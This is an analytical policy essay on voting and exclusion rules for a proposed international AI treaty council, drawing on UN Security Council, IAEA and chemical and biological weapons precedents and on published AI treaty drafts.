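Whether Britain is excluded depends on how the treaty measures a research team. Thirty people are a small part of OpenAI's staff, so a test by headcount would probably not exclude Britain. But ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reports that the London staff will "own key components" of the company's frontier research, so a test by role might. The answer could also change as the company hires. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that the company has about 200 London staff of all kinds and that the new office will have room for 544. It also reports that OpenAI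 had paused its main data centre project in Britain, so the chip test would not exclude Britain.

The funding test would also apply to models trained outside Abu Dhabi. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE* describes reciprocal Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States, so the UAE could lose its vote on a model trained in Texas. Varghese notes in *New update on Stargate UAE* that Japan's SoftBank is another partner. If the test also counted private investors, Japan would lose its vote too.

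The head office test works best here. It excludes the government with the most to lose, and the head office's location is easy to check before training starts. The UAE also has a lot at stake and would keep its vote, but one extra vote rarely changes the outcome under a two-thirds rule.

### Whether a state that backs a party is itself a party

Some Security Council members have argued for a much wider test, under which a state that supports a party becomes a party too. The argument came up in October 1974, when the Council considered recommending South Africa's expulsion from the UN over apartheid. South Africa had no seat on the Council. According to Security Council Report, the issue was whether members that gave another state substantial diplomatic, political and military support had to abstain.

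France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed the draft. The vote was ten in favour, three against and two abstentions, according to a United Nations table of that year's votes, so the draft would have passed if the three had abstained. In the General Assembly debate that followed, one delegate said that only the support of these three governments kept the apartheid regime in the organisation, according to the United Nations record. It was still a poor case for the duty to abstain, because that duty doesn't cover expulsion, which comes under Article 6 of the Charter. The three could lawfully have voted even if they had been parties to the dispute.

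Security Council Report's *S/PV.2949* shows that Cuba raised Article 27(3) again on 24 October 1990, at a meeting on the occupied Arab territories. This time Cuba suggested that the duty to abstain might cover any state with an "intimate connection with a particular issue", presumably meaning the United States, as Israel's main supporter. Requiring the United States to abstain would not have changed the result, because all fifteen members voted for the resolution, according to the United Nations table for 1990.

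The latest version of the argument concerns Russia's veto of the Sudan draft in November 2024. Bhattacharjee argues that Russia had to abstain because its involvement in the war, with its "deep material and strategic stakes", made it a party. The draft would have passed if Russia had abstained.

The claim has moral force but is legally weak. A dispute needs two sides that disagree, and Sudan's government had no complaint against Russia over the vote. Cyprus Mail's *Russia vetoes UN Security Council action on Sudan war* (2024) reports that the army-aligned foreign ministry commended the Russian position. A supporter of the wide test could reply that the maxim against judging one's own case is about interests, and that a state with a stake in a war has an interest in the vote whether or not anyone complains.

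But many states have a stake in Sudan. *Sudan Has Become a Transnational Marketplace of Violence* (Ali and Diamond, 2026) names foreign states, private military contractors and criminal networks among the most consequential drivers of the war. Amnesty International found in 2024 that recently made weapons from Russia, China, Turkey and the UAE, among others, had reached the fighting. A test based on the origin of weapons would therefore have excluded China as well, although it voted for the draft.

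Supplying an AI developer is the equivalent of arming a party. Most frontier developers depend on chips made with Dutch machines and combined with South Korean memory. If material support made a state a party, the Netherlands and South Korea would lose their votes in nearly every review, whether the developer was American or Chinese.

### How a wide test empties the room

In 1951, when the Security Council was considering Egypt's restrictions on shipping bound for Israel through the Suez Canal, Egypt argued for a broad test of who counts as a party to a dispute. It said that France, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States were parties because they had all protested against the restrictions. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to act, so excluding those five would have left too few to pass any resolution. All five voted, and the Council decided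 by eight votes to none, with three abstentions, to call on Egypt to end the restrictions.

The same thing could happen on a 35-seat AI council where a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members still eligible to vote, and at least 18 votes. Each row in this table adds to the exclusions in the row above.

| States excluded | Total excluded | Members left | Votes needed | Members needed to block |
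|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accused state | 1 | 34 | 23 | 12 |
| The hosts of the chips and the research team | 3 | 32 | 22 | 11 |
| Two states that invested | 5 | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| One rival | 6 | 29 | 20 | 10 |
| Ten allies of the accused state | 16 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Two more allies | 18 | 17 | 18 | None, since nothing can pass |

An accused state could therefore defend itself by arguing for more exclusions. Without the 18-vote floor, the council could still act after the last step, but with only 12 members in favour.

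Excluding allies would also be lopsided. The United States has defence treaties with more than 35 countries and China has only one, with North Korea, so a test based on such treaties would bar dozens of governments from voting in an American case but only one in a Chinese case. Other ties, such as trade or loans, matter just as much but are harder to define. It is better to let allies vote and set the required majority low enough that they can't easily block a decision. Belarus could protect Russia in the OSCE only because a single objection was enough to block one.

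Governments that invest in a developer are a similar case. A government whose wealth fund owns a few per cent of a developer has a reason to vote against a halt, but so does a government whose economy depends on the developer's products. Requiring governments to disclose such investments before the vote would let other members take them into account when judging those governments' arguments, without taking away any member's vote.

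A rival that gains from a halt, such as China in a review of an American model, is the hardest state to justify including. But it is unclear which states count as rivals, since France, Britain, South Korea and the UAE all have developers that could benefit if OpenAI or Anthropic had to stop. Excluding China would also remove one of the few members with enough expertise to question the tests properly.

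The International Court of Justice deals with partiality among its judges differently. A judge who is a national of one party may still sit, and a party without a judge of its nationality may appoint one for the case. The two are likely to offset each other, and the neutral judges decide. On an AI council, the accused state and its main rival would both keep their votes, which is fair between them but gives up the exclusion rule. This could work only if neither had a veto. A narrower answer is to accept the rival's single vote and ensure it cannot decide the result. With 23 votes needed out of 34, China would have to persuade 22 other governments.

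### The complaining state and joint reviews

Existing rules are much firmer about excluding the state that complains. Article 27(3) applies to both sides of a dispute, and Argentina, the complainant in the Eichmann case, did not take part in the 1960 vote, according to the United Nations entry on the case. The aviation and chemical weapons treaties also exclude complainants. An AI agreement should do the same, because this has few drawbacks and makes excluding the accused state look less like a punishment.

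States can abuse such a rule in two ways. A government that wants to keep its vote can ask a friendly government to file the complaint. An accused state can provoke a critic into filing a complaint, or file one against the critic's developer, so that the critic loses its vote too. Both problems mostly disappear if testers open reviews when a model reaches a certain size or score, because there is then no complainant.

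If a review covers American and Chinese models together and each state loses its vote only on its own model, each could protect the other. Poland and Hungary exposed the same problem in the EU. On a council with vetoes, this is enough to defeat both findings. On a 35-seat council with a two-thirds rule, excluding both states from both votes has little direct effect, because it takes 12 members to block a finding whether one state is excluded or both are. The main benefit is that neither state has a vote to trade.

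The Executive Council in the 2025 draft treaty has only two members, so excluding both states would leave nobody to vote. Excluding both from the Security Council would leave thirteen members, but France, Russia and the United Kingdom would still have vetoes. An exclusion rule for joint reviews therefore needs a larger council in which no remaining member has a veto.

The council should still vote on each model separately. If it has to accept or reject all the findings together, members who doubt the evidence against one model will vote down a clear case against the other. The council can announce the results together, so that neither government has time to retaliate between the two votes.

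These choices could go into a single clause:

*The accused state is the state where the developer's parent company had its head office two years before training began, or its first head office if the company is younger. Neither the accused state nor a state that requested the review may vote on it. If the council considers models from several accused states within ninety days, none of those states may vote on any of the models. A member does not lose its vote because it hosts chips or staff, invests in the developer, or is an ally or rival of the accused state.*

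Under the ninety-day provision, a state could ask for a review of a rival's model just to remove the rival's vote. To prevent this, only reviews that the testers open should count.

### Who decides which state is excluded

Somebody has to apply even a clear test. Sievers and Daws record that in July 2016 Ukraine, then an elected member of the Security Council, called for "clear proceedings" to put Article 27(3) into practice. The Council has not adopted any. An AI agreement could give the decision to any of five bodies or instruments.

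| Who decides | Vote on who may vote? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The members | Always | A majority can remove its opponents |
| The chair | Only if a member challenges the ruling | The chair represents a government |
| A court | Not on the ruling, but perhaps on whether to ask for it | Slow |
| A technical secretariat | No, unless members can overrule it | Governments can put pressure on its head |
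| A list in the treaty | No | Goes out of date |

Letting the members decide which state to exclude risks a double veto wherever vetoes exist. Even without vetoes, a majority could change the result by excluding an opponent. Suppose 22 of the 34 voting members favour a determination and 12 oppose it, so it falls one vote short of the required 23. If the majority first votes to exclude one opponent as an investor, 33 members remain, the requirement falls to 22, and the determination passes.

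A chair can rule within minutes, as the Security Council's President did on Syria and Lebanon in 1946, but the chair may come from the accused state or depend on it. The reversed vote proposed earlier for challenges to the chair's ruling makes a vote less likely, but one could still happen.

A court would have more authority, but a training run could finish before it ruled. The Permanent Court took about two months to give its opinion on Mosul. The International Court of Justice gave judgment in the Qatar appeals two years after the ICAO Council's decisions. If the council has to vote to request an opinion, members will have the same argument over who may vote on the request. The treaty could avoid this by letting any member go to the court directly. It could also give the court a few weeks to rule and keep the exclusion in force until then.

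A secretariat could apply the head office test as a clerical task, by keeping a register that lists one state for each developer and checking it when a review opens. But a powerful government could retaliate against the official in charge. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in the middle of his term. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The head of an AI secretariat would need a fixed term and protection from dismissal over a ruling.

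A fixed list of states or companies leaves the least to argue about, but it becomes outdated. Article 23 of the UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members. AI companies change faster than states do. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, had a model close to the frontier by early 2025. The best combination is probably a fixed test in the treaty, a register that the secretariat updates, and direct appeal to a court, none of which requires a vote on who may vote.

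Regional groups can sometimes keep an accused state off a council altogether, which leaves it with no vote to exclude. Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* that in November 2026 Sudan was missing from Africa's new line-up for the Executive Council of the chemical weapons organisation, which was examining allegations that Sudan's army had used such weapons. This approach works only against states that need their neighbours' support to get a seat, and the United States and China would almost certainly insist on permanent seats.

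## Separating the finding of fact from its consequences

Naming the accused state leaves open which votes it should lose. In a review, testers first find out what the model can do, and governments then decide how to respond. An exclusion rule is much easier to defend at the first stage.

The principle that no one should judge their own case applies better to a vote on a test result than to a vote on what policy to adopt. The accused state also gives up less by sitting out the vote on the test result, because an investigation ends, while a country could lose its leading industry if development were halted. The UN Charter makes a similar distinction by requiring parties to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on investigations under Chapter VI, but not from votes on coercive measures.

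With AI, the finding of fact is harder to separate from its consequences. Thorough testing may require access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who copies the weights has the model. If the finding automatically triggers a halt, a vote on the facts is also a vote on the halt, and governments will treat it as one.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

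The closest case to an AI review concerns biological research. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added site visits and independent investigations. A party that suspects a breach can instead ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, with "all possible evidence". The Council may then open an investigation, but any measures would require a further decision.

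Accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention raise the same problems as accusations about AI. The same research can be harmless or dangerous, the accused state controls the laboratories that hold the evidence, and it may have a veto. In 2022, Russia became the first state to use Article VI of the convention, which lets states bring complaints to the UN Security Council.

- March: Russia told the Security Council that the US Defense Department was funding and supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine that worked on dangerous pathogens. The United States denied it, and the UN's disarmament chief knew of no biological weapons programme there.
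- June: Russia sent written questions to both governments and requested a formal consultative meeting.
- September: 89 states met in Geneva. The United States and Ukraine answered the allegations, but the states could not agree on an outcome.
- October: Russia lodged its complaint with the Security Council. The document ran to 310 pages, Lederer (2022) reported, and included a draft resolution.

The draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate within four weeks. According to a United Nations summary, the UN Secretary-General and the convention's small support unit would have assisted, but the draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would work. The commission would have included Russia, which had made the accusation, and the United States, one of the two accused states, but not Ukraine, the other accused state, which had no seat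 on the Council.

The Council voted on 2 November. The record of the UN Security Council's *9180th meeting* (2022) shows two votes in favour, from Russia and China, and three against, from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

This gave the United States a chance to revive the duty to abstain. It could have abstained and urged Russia to do the same without losing anything. Instead it voted no and, as the permanent members usually do for one another, left Russia's vote unchallenged.

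Six of the ten elected members found Russia's evidence inadequate. Before any formal investigation, Ghana wanted "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to support the charge if nobody rebutted it. Norway reviewed Russia's documents and found mostly Russia's own assertions, along with signs that the American work in Ukraine was peaceful. Ireland, Albania, Mexico and, more cautiously, Brazil reached similar conclusions.

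Several members also objected to the procedure. Mexico argued that no state can be "judge and jury" on a commission that claims to be independent, and wanted Russia excluded from it. The same argument would exclude the United States, though Mexico did not mention this. Norway thought it deeply problematic that the accuser had drafted the resolution. Kenya wanted impartial investigators whom all sides trusted. Ghana had told the Council on 27 October that only internationally recognised bodies should establish the facts, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Some of these members might have supported an inquiry by independent experts if the evidence had been better.

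### How a rule should treat an unfounded accusation

An accused state will worry that losing its vote exposes it to false charges. We can roughly test this worry by applying the changed rule to the 2022 vote and assuming every other member votes the same way.

| Rule | For the inquiry | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rule: nine votes in favour and no veto | 2 | 3 | Fails |
| Russia and the US excluded, nine votes in favour | 1 | 2 | Fails |
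| Russia and the US excluded, majority of those voting yes or no | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| Russia and the US excluded, three quarters of all 15 members needed to stop the inquiry | 1 | 2 | Goes ahead |

Excluding both the accuser and the accused does not help the accuser if the inquiry needs a fixed number of votes in favour. The inquiry would also have failed under a rule requiring a majority of those voting, but China, France and the United Kingdom would have made the decision.

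The last row applies the reversed vote that the chemical weapons treaty uses for challenge inspections. Some members would surely have voted no if abstaining had helped Russia. But stopping the inquiry would have taken 12 votes, and with China in favour only 12 other members could vote, so a single abstention would have let it through. The evidence therefore needs to be checked before a reversed vote, particularly on a small council.

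Members of a council are poorly suited to do that check. The 2022 case doesn't show how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint against the United States, because the evidence was weak and the accuser was unpopular. But France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed action on a well-founded complaint too.

An AI agreement could leave the check to the chief tester, who would open an inquiry if a complaint gave reasonable grounds. The standard can't be much higher, because most of the evidence is inside the developer's company. A statement from an employee with direct knowledge, or a leaked test result, should be enough. The agreement should also set the inquiry's mandate in advance, which would answer Norway's objection to letting the accuser write it.

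The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council consider charging an abusive complainant for an inspection. The charge would hardly deter a rich government. Publishing the chief tester's reasons for dismissing a complaint might deter it more, though Russia kept repeating its allegations after other states publicly rejected them.

### The IAEA: inspectors report and governments decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has the professional inspectors that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance. If so, the Board must call on the state to correct the violation and must report the matter to the Security Council, which may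 impose sanctions.

No rule stops an accused member of the IAEA's Board from voting. The *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, as amended to 1989, give each governor one vote and make no exception for a governor whose own state is under review. A member loses its vote if it falls two years behind on its dues, as at the UN. The General Conference, which includes all members, can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. It is unclear whether an accused member has ever voted in its own case, because the Board normally meets in private.

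The Board took two decisions on Iran in 2025 and 2026. UN Geneva (2025) reported the vote totals for the first, and AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) named the states that voted against it. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) covered the second.

| | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Found Iran in non-compliance | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
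| In favour | 19 | 23 |
| Against | 3 (Burkina Faso, China, Russia) | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) |
| Abstained | 11 | 8 |
| Did not vote | 2 | 1 |

Iran cast no vote on either occasion, so the lack of an exclusion rule made no difference. The member that did not vote in September 2026 was behind on its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A seat for Iran would not have changed either result, because these decisions need only a majority of the members voting yes or no, and no member has a veto. An AI council with the same voting rule could probably manage without an exclusion rule, though it might want one for appearances.

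The IAEA's Board has never reported a leading nuclear power for non-compliance. By 2022 it had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). All six had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and none had a veto in the Security Council. An AI agreement would have to start with the United States or China, which both have a veto.

The Board's record also shows how a compulsory consequence can distort a finding. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's inspections, criticises the Board's treatment of South Korea, which had failed to report experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. In November 2004 the Board called this a serious concern but made no formal finding, so it did not have to tell the Security Council. He thinks the reasons were at least partly political.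 The Board treated Egypt's unreported nuclear work in much the same way in 2005.

A report to the Security Council does not have to lead to punishment. The Board reported Libya in 2004 "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation. The United States lifted some of its sanctions on Libya the next month.

The Board made its finding on Iran in June 2025 but delayed the report by fifteen months. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the UK government (2026) and its co-sponsors explained that they had deferred the report at the time of the finding. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 vote, so the delay did not keep the finding free of consequences, or at least of the appearance of them. Israel must have been preparing the attack for much longer than a day, but any government facing a review will notice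 that the bombing followed the vote.

The South Korean case counts against an automatic, open-ended halt for AI, because members who think a halt is excessive will look for reasons to doubt the test. But if a finding has no automatic consequence, the accused state's allies get a second chance to protect it. One compromise is a short automatic pause after a finding, perhaps sixty days, with a separate vote on anything longer.

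Goldschmidt also proposes treating any report from the Director General on a particular state as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. One objection is that officials would then hesitate to write such reports, but Goldschmidt considers this unlikely because they would not risk covering up something that later proved serious. But testers who could shut down part of the American or Chinese economy would be under much more pressure than nuclear inspectors reporting on South Korea.

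### The expert panel on Iran

States friendly to the accused can also block an investigation. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, and the mandate for a panel of independent experts to report on violations returned with them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of that mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). Iran had no vote, so excluding it would not have changed the result.

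Russia argued that the Council's involvement had ended in October 2025, when an earlier resolution expired, and that the meeting had no legal basis. In the General Assembly two weeks later, China blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

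The United States said Russia and China vetoed the Iran sanctions panel because they wanted "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities", as quoted in Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). If so, they had a stake in the vote, and a wider exclusion rule might have covered them. But to apply that rule, the Council would first have had to establish whether they were helping Iran evade sanctions, which was the sort of question the panel existed to answer. Removing vetoes over fact-finding would be simpler.

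The panel had never started work. Council members had to appoint the experts by consensus, and for a year they failed to agree. The testers in an AI agreement should therefore have a permanent mandate, and a majority should be enough to appoint them.

In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a team that identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The following June, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where nobody has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to give its staff the same task. Syria refused to work with the new team, which relied on witnesses, samples, munition remnants and other evidence. In April 2020 the team reported that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

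### What the accused state can withhold

An unreleased AI model may leave no evidence outside the company that trained it, whereas a chemical attack leaves victims and contaminated soil. The developer holds the weights, the training records and its own test results, and controls the computers that run the model. A state with no vote can still deny testers access to all of this, much as Yugoslavia kept the CSCE's missions out of Kosovo.

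What testers can find out depends on the kind of access they get.

| Access | What testers can examine | What the developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model answers ordinary users | Abilities that its safeguards block, and stronger unreleased versions |
| A version without safeguards, with its written reasoning | Most dangerous abilities | Whether this is the strongest version |
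| The ability to train the model further | Abilities that the model does not show in ordinary tests | Other versions |
| The weights and the training records | Nearly everything above, without relying on the developer's computers | Any model missing from the records |

In 2026, most outside testing of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret, depends on the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research negotiate access for each model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the model was trained, but also required METR to get its approval before publishing the report. Such a requirement may be acceptable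 in a voluntary arrangement, but it would be hard to defend in a determination.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to give any evaluator access. Under the EU's AI Act, from August 2026 the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers models on the EU market, so it may not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

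Chinese developers that publish their weights have less to withhold. The US center tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 by downloading them, without needing the company's cooperation. Under an agreement that relied on voluntary access, testers would therefore examine released Chinese models more thoroughly than closed American ones, and Chinese negotiators would have reason to object. But once weights are public, a halt can't recall the copies, so testers need access to Chinese models before release as well.

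### Hearings, testers and refused access

A right to be heard makes the finding more accurate as well as fairer. A model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and the developer is best placed to show this. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, the Board must give a state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it before making a report. Carlson adds that the agency should seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. An AI agreement should give the same right to the developer, because its government may know little about the training run. The hearing also needs a deadline. Iran had opportunities to explain itself from 2019 until the Board made its finding in 2025.

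A finding should require more proof than opening an inquiry, but not so much that only the accused could supply it. Carlson points to the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, under which a breach must be more likely than not. For AI, testers would have to conclude that the model probably has the ability, but they would not need to demonstrate it in every trial.

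Independent testers need protection from the accused state as well as from the council. IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments, but a state can reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Experts in frontier AI are similarly scarce, and many have worked for the companies under review or own shares in them. The treaty should exclude testers with a financial interest in the developer or its competitors, and let the accused state reject no more than one or two testers.

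None of this helps if the testers never see the model. The IAEA's standard agreements allow the Board to report a state when the agency is "not able to verify" that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, so the Board doesn't have to prove that the state has built a bomb. The Board also relied on this provision in June 2025. According to its resolution (IAEA, 2025), Iran had impeded inspectors, cleaned up suspect locations and failed to give credible explanations for traces of uranium.

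An AI agreement could go further and presume that a model has crossed the threshold if the developer or its government refuses access, so that a refusal no longer prevents a finding. A developer whose model is below the threshold would then have a strong reason to let the testers in. A developer whose model is well above it would have less reason, because the finding would be the same either way. If that developer refused, the council would reach a decision without learning how capable the model is.

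The IAEA has had that experience with Iran. A year after the finding, an IAEA resolution (2026) recorded that Iran had still not provided the information and access inspectors had requested. Murphy reported that in September 2026 inspectors still could not visit the bombed enrichment plants or account for Iran's enriched uranium.

Iran's defence shows why a presumption needs an exception. Its government argues that military attacks and continuing threats have made safe access impossible, according to bne IntelliNews. This is a serious argument about the bombed sites, but it doesn't apply to the original finding, which predates the attacks and concerns other locations. An AI developer could similarly claim that a cyberattack or the risk of theft made it unsafe to give testers access to its systems. The exception should require the developer to prove the danger and offer another way to test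 the model, such as letting testers use the company's own secured computers. Claiming national security without proof should not be enough, because every government would then do so.

These safeguards could go into a clause like this:

*Testing begins when a model passes the size set in the annex, or when the chief tester finds reasonable grounds in a complaint. The developer and the accused state may see the evidence and have fourteen days to reply. If the testers do not receive the access listed in the annex within ten days of asking, they shall treat the model as over the threshold until they do, unless the developer proves that access is unsafe and offers an adequate alternative. The testers' finding starts a pause of sixty days. The council may set the finding aside, or extend the pause for a fixed period, by two thirds of the members other than the accused state and any complaining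 state.*

If the members split evenly, the finding stands and the pause ends after sixty days. On a 35-seat council with only the accused state excluded, that state's allies need 23 votes to overturn the finding but only 12 to prevent a longer pause.

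## Getting a leading AI state to accept the rule and stay bound

All of these clauses depend on the United States and China having signed the agreement. A government that expects to be accused may refuse to join, or may leave when a finding goes against it. The risk it faces depends largely on who votes.

### An American model before three bodies

Suppose an American company trains a model, and testers conclude that it has crossed the threshold for helping a novice build a biological weapon. China calls for a halt, while the US government disputes the test.

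A disagreement over whether a model passed a test would probably count as a dispute in the Security Council. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1924 that a dispute can be "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", and a test result is a point of fact. A party to a dispute must abstain from some Council votes, but not from votes on coercive measures, so the United States could still veto an order to stop training.

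If the United States did abstain on a recommendation, China would have to abstain too, as the other party to the dispute. The draft would then need nine votes from the remaining 13 members, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom could each veto it. France and the United Kingdom have not vetoed anything since 1989 and would probably rather abstain, but if both did, three more abstentions would defeat the draft. Even if the draft passed, it would only advise the US government to act.

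Suppose a worldwide AI forum copied the CSCE's exception, which covers only "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of commitments. Crossing a threshold would violate nothing unless the members had promised to prevent it, and a developer may discover an ability only after training has finished. The US government could also claim to have corrected the problem by keeping the model off the market. A drafter would therefore have to make the exception depend on a finding by the testers instead of a violation. The drafter would also have to remove the exception's limit to steps outside the state's territory, since the training may take place inside it.

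Even with those changes, one ally of the United States could block the decision. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Daily Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The vote suggests that most allies will not automatically side with Washington on AI. But under consensus minus one, with the United States excluded, Paraguay's objection alone would have stopped the panel.

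The third body is a 35-seat treaty council with the exclusion clause proposed earlier and no vetoes. The testers' finding has already started a sixty-day pause, and the council votes on whether to extend it. An extension takes two thirds of the members other than the accused state. The table uses invented seats and assumes that allies and partners always protect their patron and that everyone else votes for the extension.

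| Members | Seats | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | Excluded | For |
| China | 1 | For | Excluded |
| US allies | 12 | Against | For |
| Chinese partners | 5 | For | Against |
| Other states | 16 | For | For |
| Votes in favour | | 22 | 29 |
| Votes needed | | 23 | 23 |
| Result | | Fails | Passes |

The proposal to extend the halt on the American model falls one vote short. It would pass if a single US ally broke with the United States, as nearly all of them did over the UN panel.

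The exclusion changes very little, because the United States would need 12 allies to block the extension with it and 11 without it. The bigger concession is giving up the kind of veto it has in the Security Council. An American negotiator who understood this might accept the exclusion clause easily and fight over the veto and the allocation of seats.

### The same vote on a Chinese model

In the Security Council, either China or the United States could veto an order to halt training. If both abstained on a recommendation, China could rely on Russia to protect it more than the United States could rely on France or the United Kingdom. Russia uses its veto often, as it did alongside China over the Iran panel, while France and the United Kingdom do not habitually use theirs for the United States.

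Russia or any other friendly government could also protect China under consensus minus one. The test of a violation might fit a Chinese case better if the developer had published the model's weights, since China could then hardly claim to have corrected the problem. But a halt would achieve less in that case, because it could stop only the next model.

China is in a much weaker position than the United States in the treaty council. The 12 US allies can block an extension on their own, while China's five partners need seven of the 16 other states to join them. To have the testers' finding set aside, the United States would need all its allies and 11 of the other states. China would be two votes short even with its five partners and all 16 others.

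These numbers may understate China's support. China negotiates at the UN with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group and China in the debate on the AI panel. On a council with many seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America, China could probably get seven votes. Chinese negotiators would therefore want seats allocated by region, while American negotiators would want them to go to states with large AI industries, many of which are US allies.

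### Voting rules in the AI treaty proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal. It was published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement would create a council with two members, the United States and China. Its articles on the council, inspections, disputes and the use of force contain no rule excluding an accused state from votes.

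| Decision | Article | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | IV | Inspectors from either government |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | IV | Either government |
| Order a challenge inspection | X | Either government |
| Find that a state has violated the agreement | XI | Probably either government |
| Act alone against a suspected violator | XII | Nobody, though the council reviews it later |
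| Amend the agreement | XIV | Either government |

The entry for violations is uncertain because the draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. A ruling on a complaint is arguably reactive, so it may not require consensus. But the draft doesn't specify what would be required instead, and with two members the only alternative is for one of them to decide alone.

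If the United States and China disagree about a training run, it cannot start, but a run already under way can continue. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing before it begins. After that, the agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but either government can veto the order. An American company could get approval in January, discover a dangerous ability in March and keep training if the US government vetoed a pause.

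Having approvals lapse after thirty days is a small change that would fix this. Both governments would have to keep renewing them, so China could end the training run by declining to. An exclusion rule can't work in a two-member council, but expiring approvals would have much the same effect. They would also let either government stop the other's training for purely commercial reasons. The original approval clause already allows that, so each government would have to fear retaliation against its own companies.

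Article XII is harder to reconcile with the idea that nobody should judge their own case. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits may act alone, if necessary by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, parties should try sanctions and other measures first. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block an adverse finding about its own action. An accused state could veto nearly every joint decision against it but would have no protection if its rival judged it guilty and acted alone, so it might reasonably prefer to lose a vote.

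MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. An exclusion rule would need a larger council, which MIRI does not assume will exist.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the same team and on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a larger council, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Each has one vote, and most decisions need a majority. The article on voting provides for no vetoes or exclusions. If the United States were accused, it would therefore vote on an inspection of its own company, but it would need the support of seven other members to block the inspection.

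That draft does not define its majorities clearly. It requires "a majority" to approve an inspection without specifying whether that means a majority of all members or of those who vote. For emergency changes to the training limits, the text requires a majority of members "present and voting", but the accompanying notes refer to a majority of the council's members. If only the ten members needed for a quorum attend and all vote, six could approve a change under the text, while the notes would require eight.

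Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a different arrangement, in which a single international project has a monopoly on developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Its preferred model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, which weighted votes by investment. Under Intelsat's interim rules, the American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the vote, and important decisions needed at least another 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone.

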